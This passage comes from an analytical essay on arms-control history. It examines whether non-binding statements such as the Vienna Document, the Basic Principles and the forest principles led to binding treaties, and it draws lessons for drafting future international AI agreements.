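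Governments lowered the triggers in the 1992 document (available online from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS). They also limited each state to one exercise above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks every two years, and to six a year that were smaller than that but above 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A single non-binding text therefore contained duties to notify, consult and limit exercises. The limits may have ruled out few exercises that governments still wanted to hold, though, because the Soviet Union had dissolved a few months earlier and armies across Europe were shrinking.

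Governments revised the document again in 1994. In the *Vienna Document 1999 of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1999) of the OSCE, formerly the CSCE, they added two triggers, for armoured vehicles and artillery, so that an exercise with few soldiers but a lot of heavy equipment would also count. The most recent version took effect on 1 December 2011. The OSCE wrote in an article on this version, the *Vienna Document 2011*, that its adoption had ended an eleven-year deadlock. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) gives the same thresholds for this version as for the previous one.

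| Text | Size that triggers notice | Notice period | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | None; observers only if the host chooses to invite them |
| Stockholm 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Observers from 17,000 troops; up to three inspections a year, with no right of refusal |
| Vienna 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | Inspections and observers as in 1986; yearly data exchange; questions about unusual activities |
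| Vienna 1992 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | Observers from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; inspections; visits to units to check the yearly data |
| Vienna 1999 | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | 42 days | As in 1992, with observers also from 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Vienna 2011 | As in 1999 | 42 days | As in 1999 |

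Precision clearly increased. Delegation increased less, because the inspectors came from other participating governments and no independent body ruled on whether a state had complied. Obligation increased only from a voluntary measure to a politically binding one. The OSCE fact sheet *The Vienna Document 1999* (1999) calls the document politically binding "like other OSCE commitments".

At least one government took the Vienna Document seriously even though it was non-binding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006) is a standing instruction to the American armed forces. Its references include a Defense Department directive on complying with arms control agreements, so American officers were carrying out the document through much the same procedures as a treaty.

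### The treaty on conventional forces

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited how many heavy weapons the two alliances could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990, two days after the CSCE adopted the first Vienna Document. Together, the two sides could keep up to 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 40,000 artillery pieces and 13,600 combat aircraft. In the preamble to a later agreement adapting the treaty, printed in the Netherlands' Officiële bekendmakingen (2001), the parties listed these limits and noted that they had met them. As a treaty, it also defined the equipment exactly. Under the *CFE Treaty* (1990), for example, a tracked vehicle counts as a battle tank only if it weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen.

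The treaty and the Vienna Document both came out of the third CSCE follow-up meeting, in Vienna. In January 1989 the meeting's concluding document gave all 35 states a mandate for new talks on confidence-building, and noted that the 23 members of the two alliances would negotiate about their forces "within the framework of the CSCE process". Both sets of talks opened in Vienna that March.

The case for crediting the Helsinki text with the CFE Treaty is fairly weak. NATO governments had wanted force reductions before the Helsinki conference, and they made talks on reductions a condition of attending it. Those talks ran from 1973 to 1989 without producing an agreement. The CFE negotiators also did not make the notification rules legally binding. The Stockholm inspections may have helped by giving both alliances practice in letting the other side's officers look at their forces, but it is hard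 to say how much.

The later history of the two texts shows an advantage of the non-binding form. Governments revised both in Istanbul in November 1999. The new Vienna Document took effect, but the adapted treaty never entered into force because NATO's members would not ratify it. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in November 2023.

Russia went on applying the Vienna Document until early 2022, more than fourteen years after it had stopped applying the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Announcing an exercise is much easier for a government than keeping its tanks below a limit, so we would expect it to keep the easier promise for longer, whatever the legal form. Russia's record therefore doesn't show that political commitments are more durable than legal ones.

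### How much of this was Gorbachev?

A rival explanation is that the texts became stricter because Soviet policy changed. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and in August 1986 his government accepted inspections on Soviet territory, which made the Stockholm agreement possible. The U.S. Department of State also credits his meeting with President Reagan in Geneva in late 1985 with giving the talks political impetus.

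The timing of the changes supports this explanation. The Helsinki threshold stood for eleven years before governments cut it by almost half in 1986 and by nearly another third in 1992. They added two triggers in 1999 and have not lowered the numerical thresholds since, even though they kept meeting in the same forums under much the same procedures. The talks on force reductions followed a similar pattern. They failed for sixteen years before 1989, and then new talks produced a treaty within twenty months. If taking part in the process were enough to harden a commitment, we would expect steadier progress.

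But governments agreed on the Madrid mandate eighteen months before Gorbachev took office, when relations between the superpowers were very bad, so his policies cannot explain it. By agreeing to the mandate, the Soviet Union accepted in principle that the new measures would need verification and would apply as far as the Urals. NATO had also presented its proposals in January 1984, and the final document closely resembles them. When Soviet policy changed, the negotiators already had an agreed purpose, a draft and a deadline, and they finished within weeks.

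The most likely explanation is that the political change made strict measures possible and the Helsinki process made them quicker to agree, though nobody can say how long governments would have needed without it. If so, the Final Act was still a stepping stone, though to a stronger political text. A similar process might matter more for AI than the Helsinki process did in the 1980s, because governments may have less time to use an improvement in relations before a system reaches the milestone.

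### Ukraine's requests in 2021 and 2022

The procedure for unusual military activities faced its hardest test before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any participating state can trigger it if it is worried about unusual and unscheduled troop activity outside normal peacetime locations, without proving that anyone has crossed a numerical threshold. It asks the state responsible for an explanation, and that state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not settle the matter, the worried state can request a meeting within another 48 hours, and either side can then ask for a meeting of all the participating states. Under the OSCE's 1999 text, two of the organisation's permanent bodies jointly assess the situation and may recommend that the activity stop.

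According to the Arms Control Association, many states tried to use the procedure in April 2021 and again in December 2021, as Russian forces gathered near Ukraine's borders. In January 2022 Russia suspended its implementation of the Vienna Document, citing the pandemic. Ukraine made another request that February. Its foreign minister announced that Russia had not answered within the 48 hours, and he asked for a meeting. Russia invaded on 24 February. It permanently stopped implementing the document from March, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

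The procedure was meant to stop governments from mistaking a harmless activity for an attack. Russia's activity was not harmless, so the procedure did not fail at that purpose. A government preparing an invasion has no reason to explain its troop movements truthfully. Other governments can learn something from its silence, although by February 2022 they could see the forces in satellite images and did not need the procedure to alert them.

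The Vienna Document failed to restrain a determined state. The two bodies can only make recommendations, and the OSCE takes decisions by consensus, so a state under suspicion can block a finding against itself. Making the document a treaty would probably not have changed this, since Russia had already stopped applying a treaty covering the same forces. An arbiter outside the suspected state's control could at least have issued a finding.

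Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes using the document as a model for confidence-building measures on military AI. The right to ask questions is probably the easiest part to copy, because a government could use it on suspicion alone, before anyone had agreed how to measure a milestone. But a state secretly close to automating AI research would have the same incentive to ignore the question as Russia had, and satellites would be much less help to other governments.

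Governments were struggling to update the Vienna Document well before the war. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia proposed modernising it several times before 2014, but NATO members were not interested then, mainly because Russia had suspended the CFE Treaty. By the time they became interested, Russia no longer wanted to modernise it. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states submitted a package of changes, which Russia rejected. The German Federal Foreign Office wrote in December 2025 that the document still applied to all 57 OSCE states and that many of them were still carrying out its measures.

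### The five signs

When governments signed the Final Act, it had two of the five signs that a statement may lead to a treaty. It contained numbers, and its signatories included both superpowers and nearly all of Europe. It set a date for a further meeting but gave no mandate to negotiate, and it had no provision for checking compliance. Governments added the mandate in 1983 and compliance checks in 1986.

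There is only slight evidence that binding law later reused the wording. Under the Stockholm Document, governments had to report artillery of 100 millimetres calibre or above, and the CFE Treaty has the same cut-off, but both sets of negotiators may have taken it from ordinary military practice. Governments may also have borrowed from the treaty when they added armoured combat vehicles and artillery as triggers in 1999, since the treaty limits both.

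The notification rules therefore had four signs by 1986, but forty years later governments still have not made them a treaty. Anyone who used the signs to predict a treaty would have been wrong, although the rules did become stricter over the next thirteen years. Part of the reason there is no treaty is that the Madrid mandate, which precisely set the date, place and purpose of the talks, also specified that the result would be politically binding. If a future AI statement includes a mandate to negotiate, the legal form it prescribes for the result will matter as much as the date.

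## US–Soviet understandings that became agreements

The governments at Madrid decided in advance that their military rules would not be legally binding. The United States and the Soviet Union made no such decision in their bilateral dealings, and between 1963 and 1988 they concluded several binding agreements on nuclear weapons and avoiding war. Political statements preceded some of these agreements, and shared wording or the negotiators' stated aims can help show which agreements grew out of those statements.

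### Weapons in orbit

Western governments proposed several times between 1959 and 1962 to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. According to the U.S. State Department's short history of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union insisted on linking the question to American missile bases abroad. It dropped this demand after the two countries signed a treaty on nuclear tests in August 1963. On 19 September, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko told the United Nations General Assembly that his government wanted an agreement banning nuclear weapons in orbit. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the United States did not intend to put any there.

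The two governments also dealt with the matter privately. The U.S. State Department's *October 1963*, a list of declassified papers, includes a meeting of senior American officials on 8 October about a US–Soviet "arrangement" on weapons in orbit. Nine days later the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), in which member states welcomed what the two governments had said and called on all states to do the same. That December they adopted a longer resolution declaring legal principles for outer space, though neither resolution was a treaty.

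In 1965 and 1966 the United States pressed for a treaty that would give the resolution more substance. Both governments submitted drafts on 16 June 1966. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. Both governments signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, a little over 39 months after the first resolution.

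This treaty clearly grew from the earlier statements. In the resolution, the Assembly called on states to refrain from "placing in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". In Article IV, the parties "undertake not to place in orbit around the Earth" the same objects. The drafters turned a request into a duty, kept most of the other words, and cited both 1963 resolutions in the preamble. The U.S. State Department notes that they also modelled some provisions on the Antarctic Treaty, which presumably explains the ban on military bases on the Moon.

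The step to a treaty was unusually easy for two reasons. First, the United States had already said that it did not intend to orbit such weapons, so the ban required little change in its plans and was shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. Second, American officials supported a resolution without verification provisions because they estimated that US tracking systems could detect launches. Governments have no comparable way to monitor AI research inside another country's data centres.

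The Outer Space Treaty also contains two small triggered duties. A state must immediately tell the others, or the UN Secretary-General, if it discovers anything in space that could endanger astronauts. It must also consult other states before starting an activity that it has reason to believe could harmfully interfere with their work in space. The state planning the activity judges whether it poses that risk, so the second duty is easy to avoid.

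### The test moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while their negotiators worked on a permanent ban, and the moratorium lasted until September 1961. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the main dispute in the talks was over inspections. Western governments wanted inspectors on the ground because they doubted that seismic instruments could identify every underground test. The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and reveal that it had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver.

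The talks collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. They resumed under President Kennedy in the spring of 1961 and soon stalled over inspections again. That September the Soviet Union began testing in the atmosphere again. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, lawmakers and the military pressed Kennedy to respond, and he authorised underground tests the same month.

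The broken moratorium made the American government more insistent on a treaty. When India proposed that the General Assembly call for an uninspected ban on all tests, the Kennedy administration replied that the nuclear powers should end testing by concluding a treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also records that in November 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to promise that the United States would hold off testing until there was a treaty. He argued that it was only fair for the American programme to continue because the Soviet Union had broken the moratorium.

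The informal commitment failed, which became a reason to demand a formal one. But a broken promise also leaves less trust to negotiate with, and the two governments took nearly two more years to reach a treaty. Neither the stepping-stone argument nor the substitution argument quite describes this case.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed the lines of a September 1961 proposal by Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ban only tests in the atmosphere, because governments could detect those without inspections. Moscow said then that it would accept only a comprehensive ban, but it changed its position in the summer of 1963. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the delegations issued a joint statement on 25 July (American Presidency Project, *Joint Statement by the Heads of Delegations*, 1963). The treaty, signed on 5 August, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer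 space and under water. According to the Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a state may still test underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves its territory.

The moratorium had also covered underground tests, so the governments promised more informally than they later accepted in law. Defenders of soft law would expect this, but the broader promise lasted under three years, which is less favorable to their case. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, write that pressure on both sides to test ended the moratorium and shaped the treaty.

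The treaty's scope came from the 1961 proposal, and its negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, so it would be a stretch to say that the treaty grew out of the moratorium. The moratorium may have helped to keep the negotiators at the table. Agreement became possible in 1963 mainly because the two sides dropped the part of the ban they could not agree how to verify. Negotiators on AI might similarly have to limit a first treaty to activities that outsiders can observe, even if those are not the most dangerous ones.

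### A promise to consult

On 29 May 1972, at a summit in Moscow, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Relations, a declaration on how the two countries would treat each other. They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and to prevent nuclear war. In the text the United Nations circulated, they also disclaimed any special rights in world affairs. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* harshly criticizes the declaration. The Soviets wrote the draft, the Americans accepted it without significant changes, and in this account its grand language hid every conflict of interest between them.

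Just under thirteen months later, on 22 June 1973, the same two leaders signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* in Washington. This one was legally binding, with parties, articles and a date of entry into force. The United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* (1974) records that the United States registered it in February 1974. The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act later declared their own text ineligible for registration.

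In the agreement's preamble, Nixon and Brezhnev stated that they were "proceeding from" the Basic Principles. They also copied a phrase from the Basic Principles about preventing "situations capable of causing a dangerous exacerbation of their relations", wording that two drafters would not come up with independently. In this sense, the agreement grew from the declaration. But the two leaders had already exchanged ideas about preventing nuclear war at the end of the 1972 summit, so they might well have reached a similar agreement without signing the declaration first.

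Most of the agreement is as general as the declaration was. In Article I, the parties agree that removing the danger of nuclear war is "an objective of their policies". But Article IV creates a triggered duty to consult. If relations between the two countries, or between either of them and a third, "appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict", the United States and the Soviet Union must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the risk. The same applies if a dispute between other countries appears to risk drawing either party into nuclear war.

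This clause has high obligation, low precision, and no delegation, in Abbott and colleagues' terms. Nixon and Brezhnev did not specify how great a risk had to be, who had to perceive it, who should call whom, or how soon.

### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, less than four months after the signing. The Soviet Union armed the two Arab states and the United States armed Israel, so this was the kind of war Article IV was meant to cover.

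The clause had little visible effect at the start. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, reports that Egypt's president told the Soviet ambassador on 3 October that war was imminent. In a message to Washington on 6 October, after the fighting had begun, the Soviet government was evasive about when it had found out. It could have argued that it had no duty to consult, since a regional war does not necessarily risk a nuclear one.

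The superpowers then talked a great deal. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, flew to Moscow and agreed the terms of a ceasefire with Brezhnev on 21 October 1973. The ceasefire broke down almost at once, and Israeli forces went on to surround an Egyptian army. On 23 October Brezhnev complained over the hotline, the direct link between the two capitals. His message, printed as *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), arrived at 12:36 p.m., and Nixon answered 34 minutes later.

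The next evening was more dangerous. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev proposed that both countries send troops to Egypt to enforce the ceasefire. If the United States would not act jointly, he wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". The U.S. Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history, reconstructs what happened next:

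- At 9:35 p.m. the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read the letter to Kissinger over the telephone.
- Around 10:40 p.m. Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and a few others met in the White House while Nixon slept.
- At 11:41 p.m. they put American forces around the world on DEFCON 3, their highest readiness since the Cuban missile crisis.
- At 5:40 a.m. they sent Brezhnev a reply in Nixon's name.

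American officials therefore raised the readiness of their nuclear forces about two hours after hearing from Brezhnev, and answered him six hours after that. They wanted the alert to shock him into backing down. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to consult immediately, although they could have argued that Brezhnev had broken the agreement first by threatening to act alone. He could have replied that his letter proposing joint action was a consultation, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

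They had also badly misread each other. Kissinger thought hardliners had forced Brezhnev to make the threat, but according to the U.S. Department of Defense, Brezhnev had added it himself as a bluff, and the Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene. More consultation might not have cleared this up, since someone who is bluffing will not admit it when asked.

In *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, Dobrynin (1973) suggested that Moscow invoke Article IV to ask why American forces were on alert, and that it announce the request publicly to counter the White House's version of events. His suggestion doesn't show that Moscow made the request. Dobrynin (1973) copied out Brezhnev's actual reply in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*. Its closing lines dealt with ceasefire observers and Israel's compliance. Kissinger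 was clearly satisfied with the reply, and the crisis passed.

The agreement seems to have added very little to the channels that already existed. Arguably, the wider relationship behind it helped. Kissinger told his staff on 23 October, the day before the alert, that without close ties to the Soviet Union "this thing could have easily escalated". The lesson for drafting a duty to consult about AI is that the clause should specify how many hours "immediately" allows and rule out some of the actions a government might otherwise take before consulting.

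### Hotlines and notices

The agreements on accidents are much plainer texts, and hardly any began as declarations. The first was the hotline, which the two governments set up through a memorandum of understanding in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. The Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* notes that the United States used it during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet movements, and that the two sides agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988.

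The 1971 accidents agreement is the nearest thing in this history to a triggered duty to notify. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where a working group had studied how to exchange information after a nuclear incident. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* gives the text, under which each government must notify the other:

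- immediately, of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, if it could create a risk of nuclear war;
- immediately, if its warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference, again if this could create such a risk;
- in advance, of any planned missile launch that will go beyond its own territory towards the other country.

The first two duties depend on a government's judgement of the risk when it may be embarrassed or frightened. The third depends on where a missile will fly, which the other side can check afterwards by radar. The same difference will probably arise in an AI agreement. A duty to report "dangerous" results leaves the reporting government to decide what is dangerous, while a duty to report every training run above a certain size does not.

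Governments later tightened the third duty. In November 1985, President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in a joint statement in Geneva that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also agreed that experts should study the idea of centres to reduce nuclear risk. Their governments signed an agreement creating the centres on 15 September 1987. In May 1988 they signed another, requiring each side to give at least 24 hours' notice through the centres of every long-range ballistic missile launch, whatever its direction.

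The preamble of the 1988 agreement, reprinted in Russian Life (2009), repeats the Geneva statement's sentence about nuclear war word for word. A sentence in a preamble creates no obligation, however, and the duty to announce launches came from the 1971 agreement, whose obligations the parties also reaffirmed. There is a stronger case that the statement led to the 1987 centres, because the experts began their work as a result of it, although two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had already been promoting the idea for several years.

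### Incidents at sea

As secretary of the navy, Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships had been bumping into each other, and aircraft had been making threatening passes over the other side's vessels. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, says the talks succeeded because naval staffs negotiated away from political attention, in two sessions of nine days each.

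The rules bar captains and pilots from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, shining lights on the bridge or interfering with a formation, and they require a ship that is watching another to keep a safe distance. FAS also lists a duty to give, as a rule, three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. A navy that objects to an incident complains through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Delegations from both navies meet once a year to review that year's incidents.

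The drafters never specified a "safe distance" in metres. The yearly meeting makes up for much of this vagueness, because the same professionals return to discuss actual cases and can settle what is acceptable as they go. The first round of meetings also produced a protocol in May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships.

The arrangement came under strain in the spring of 1980, a few months after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the head of the American navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected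 that the Soviets might then claim a breach and demand a renegotiation, and pointed out that the review existed to deal with violations. The delegation went but declined the more lavish hospitality, and its hosts kept reminding the Americans that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". He also said that, after complaints, the US Navy had changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 he said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman was not a neutral judge of his own navy's agreement, and he gave no figures. Still, both he and the administration he served were hawkish, so he had little reason to flatter the Soviets.

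Other governments copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind. The American and Chinese militaries hold a comparable annual review of maritime safety, most recently in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026).

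The agreement has not ended dangerous behaviour. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*. But the two navies were still meeting nearly half a century after the signing. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reports a session in May 2021, after the pandemic prevented the 2020 session.

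Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles four days after the Incidents at Sea Agreement and eight months after the agreement on nuclear accidents, so the general declaration cannot have been a stepping stone to these detailed, binding texts. Two rivals that share a practical problem and can describe it exactly may not need a declaration.

### The cuts of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev answered on 5 October with similar measures. These announcements, known as the presidential nuclear initiatives, took thousands of warheads out of service. Bush and Gorbachev had signed a treaty on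 long-range weapons that July, after nine years of negotiation.

Both governments put speed first. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both wanted its scattered small warheads back under guard. They made the cuts without agreed inspections or definitions. The cuts were large, but perhaps not "deep" in the sense Downs and colleagues intend, since by then both governments had good reasons of their own to get rid of these weapons.

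No treaty followed, and the lack of one still causes problems. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, never covered tactical weapons, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the next day the American arms control official Thomas DiNanno called Russia's superiority in tactical weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". The initiatives may have taken the place of a treaty by removing the urgency that could have produced one in the 1990s. It is at least as likely that no treaty was achievable, because small warheads are very hard to count, and that without the initiatives thousands more of them would have stayed in service.

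Informal restraint has since returned for long-range weapons. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said in February 2026 that Russia would keep to New START's central limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them. This is similar to the two countries' position in 1958, because either can drop the promise as soon as it suspects the other of breaking it.

### The five signs

None of the statements in this history did well on the five signs.

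| Statement | Dated mandate | Numbers | Checking | Signatures that matter | Wording reused | Binding text that came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space resolution, October 1963 | No | No, a total ban | None agreed; launches visible from abroad | Yes | Yes, in the main duty | January 1967 |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | No, though talks were under way | No, a total ban | None agreed | Yes | No | August 1963, narrower |
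| Basic Principles, May 1972 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, in general language | June 1973 |
| Geneva statement, November 1985 | Expert study of risk centres, no date | None on risk reduction | No | Yes | Yes, in a preamble | September 1987 and May 1988 |
| Presidential initiatives, 1991 | No | Mostly whole categories of weapon | No | Yes | No | None |

Someone using the signs in 1963 would have wrongly expected little from the space resolution, because it showed only one of them, the right signatures. The sign about numbers partly explains the mistake, since a total ban is exact without a number: one warhead in orbit breaks it. A government could check a ban on any fully automated AI research about as easily as a numerical limit, provided everyone agreed on what "fully automated" meant.

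With only two governments involved, the signatures that matter are also there from the start, so their presence cannot distinguish the successes from the failures. The successes seem to differ in how little the binding text required the two rivals to give up. The Outer Space Treaty banned something that the United States had no plans to do, and the 1973 agreement left both sides free to decide when it applied. A test ban that covered underground tests would have required them to give up much more, and they signed one only after leaving out those tests, which both wanted to continue.

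## Statements that stalled or took a treaty's place

The negotiating history is usually the best guide to whether a statement took a treaty's place or the treaty was never possible. If essential states were refusing a treaty before anyone drafted the statement, the statement probably didn't block it. If governments that had wanted a treaty stopped asking for one afterwards and cited the statement as their reason, the statement probably did some harm.

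### Forests

In 1990 the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, called for a convention on the world's forests in time for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Many developing countries, led by Malaysia and India, saw this as an attempt by countries that had cleared much of their own forest to control everyone else's. Negotiators could not agree on one, so governments in Rio instead adopted a "Non-legally binding authoritative statement of principles" (REDD-Monitor, *The Glasgow Declaration on forests is far from unprecedented*, 2021). They promised to keep the principles under assessment but set no date for further negotiations.

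The United Nations then set up a panel on forests in 1995 and a permanent body, the UN Forum on Forests, in 2000. The forum was supposed to consider within five years whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework. When the five years were up, its members agreed in principle to negotiate, at some future date, the terms of reference for a voluntary code or international understanding, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026).

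Governments finished a non-binding text on forests in April 2007. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 April 2007* (2007) describes two weeks of difficult talks among nearly 600 participants, ending at six on a Saturday morning, so even a non-binding text was slow and hard to negotiate. The UN General Assembly adopted it that December. The
 resolution, *Non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests* (2008), recalls that governments had requested a non-binding instrument in 2006. As at Madrid, they had ruled out a treaty before the drafting began. The United Nations press release, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark International Agreement on Forests* (2007), still called the result a landmark.

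*Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (Dimitrov 2019) counts the forum among the international bodies that governments deliberately created without any power to make or carry out policy. The research draws on ten years of attending negotiations and on interviews with diplomats. Dimitrov made the substitute argument on the Ecopolitics Podcast, saying that states use such bodies as an excuse to say "We don't need anything else", which relieves the pressure on them to do more. But a government that cites the forum as its reason for refusing a treaty might have found another reason if the forum had not existed.

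A forest convention never had enough support at any one time. Malaysia came to favour one during the 1990s, but by then the United States had turned against the idea. European governments tried to negotiate a binding agreement among themselves from 2011, with a 2013 deadline, and failed. So the 1992 principles probably did not block a convention that year. The UN Forum on Forests may have made it easier to stop trying later, and this case fits the substitute argument best of those here. IISD's *UN Forum Prepares for 2030 Review of International Arrangement on Forests* reports a steep fall in voluntary contributions, which one participant attributed to the forum's image as "a talk shop".

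### The code promised for the South China Sea

China and several members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) claim overlapping parts of the South China Sea. After China occupied Mischief Reef, off the Philippines, in 1995, ASEAN's members decided they wanted a regional code of conduct. In November 2002 they and China signed a non-binding declaration instead. Two weeks later, Ralf Emmers wrote for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that the declaration was a significant retreat from the original goal of a detailed and binding code.

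The binding code had disappeared from the talks some time before. Tran (2011), in *Compromise and Cooperation on the Sea*, recounts that Malaysia and Indonesia objected to a binding text in 1999, and that the draft ASEAN took to China later that year was already "purely a political, thus non-binding, document". China rejected even that draft, and the two sides spent over two years disagreeing about which islands the code should cover and whether it should forbid new occupation and construction, until Malaysia proposed a declaration to break the deadlock. China Daily (2016), a Chinese state newspaper, also credits Malaysia with the proposal. The declaration therefore replaced a stronger political text, not a treaty that was close to agreement.

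The governments that signed ASEAN's *Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea* agreed to exercise self-restraint, which included not settling people on uninhabited reefs. They would give notice of joint military exercises "on a voluntary basis" and work "on the basis of consensus" towards the "eventual attainment" of a code. According to Emmers, China asked for the phrase about consensus and had the words "erection of structures" removed from the clause on self-restraint. From late 2013, China built artificial islands, some with runways, on reefs it already occupied. Its neighbours could complain that this was not self-restraint, but the declaration had no clause about building for them to cite.

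The signatories called themselves "Parties" and wrote that they "undertake" and "agree", all of which Aust lists as treaty words. This wording caused confusion when the Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013. China, which had resisted a binding code, argued that the declaration obliged the Philippines to settle the dispute by negotiation. In 2015 the arbitrators decided that the governments had not intended the declaration to be legally binding on how they settled disputes, and the case went ahead.

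Progress on the code has been extremely slow. According to FPRI's *Uncertain Prospects* (2020), ASEAN and China adopted guidelines in 2011 for carrying out the declaration, agreed on a list of topics for the code in 2017, and had a single negotiating draft in 2018, which they hoped to complete by 2021. ABC News' *China and ASEAN make progress on South China Sea pact* (2026) reports that they promised in 2023 to finish by 2026.

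They have missed that deadline as well. On 15 November 2026 the Philippine foreign secretary, Theresa Lazaro, announced provisional agreement on about 80 percent of the paragraphs. The open questions include the code's geographical scope and whether it will be legally binding (Cepeda, *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*, 2026). Governments were already disputing both in 1999, so the percentage probably overstates how close they are to a deal. Lazaro thought another five to six months might be enough. Singapore takes over ASEAN's chair in 2027, which is also the new target year (CNA, *ASEAN expects South China Sea Code of Conduct negotiations to conclude*, 2026).

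The declaration may have contributed to the delay, but a simpler explanation is that China was strengthening its position at sea during the talks and had little reason to hurry. Tran quotes the analyst Mark Valencia, who thought the declaration "satisfied ASEAN's thirst for political accomplishment" without improving security much. This is the argument about leaders wanting credit, but ASEAN's members kept asking for the code, so the credit did not satisfy them for long.

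### Annual returns on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has no inspection system. In September 1986 its parties made a political commitment to exchange information every year on subjects such as laboratories that handle the most dangerous organisms and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added other subjects, including vaccine plants and past weapons programmes.

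An unusual outbreak triggers a duty to report it. The state where people fall ill decides whether the outbreak is unusual, so a government that accidentally caused one in a secret laboratory can easily call it normal.

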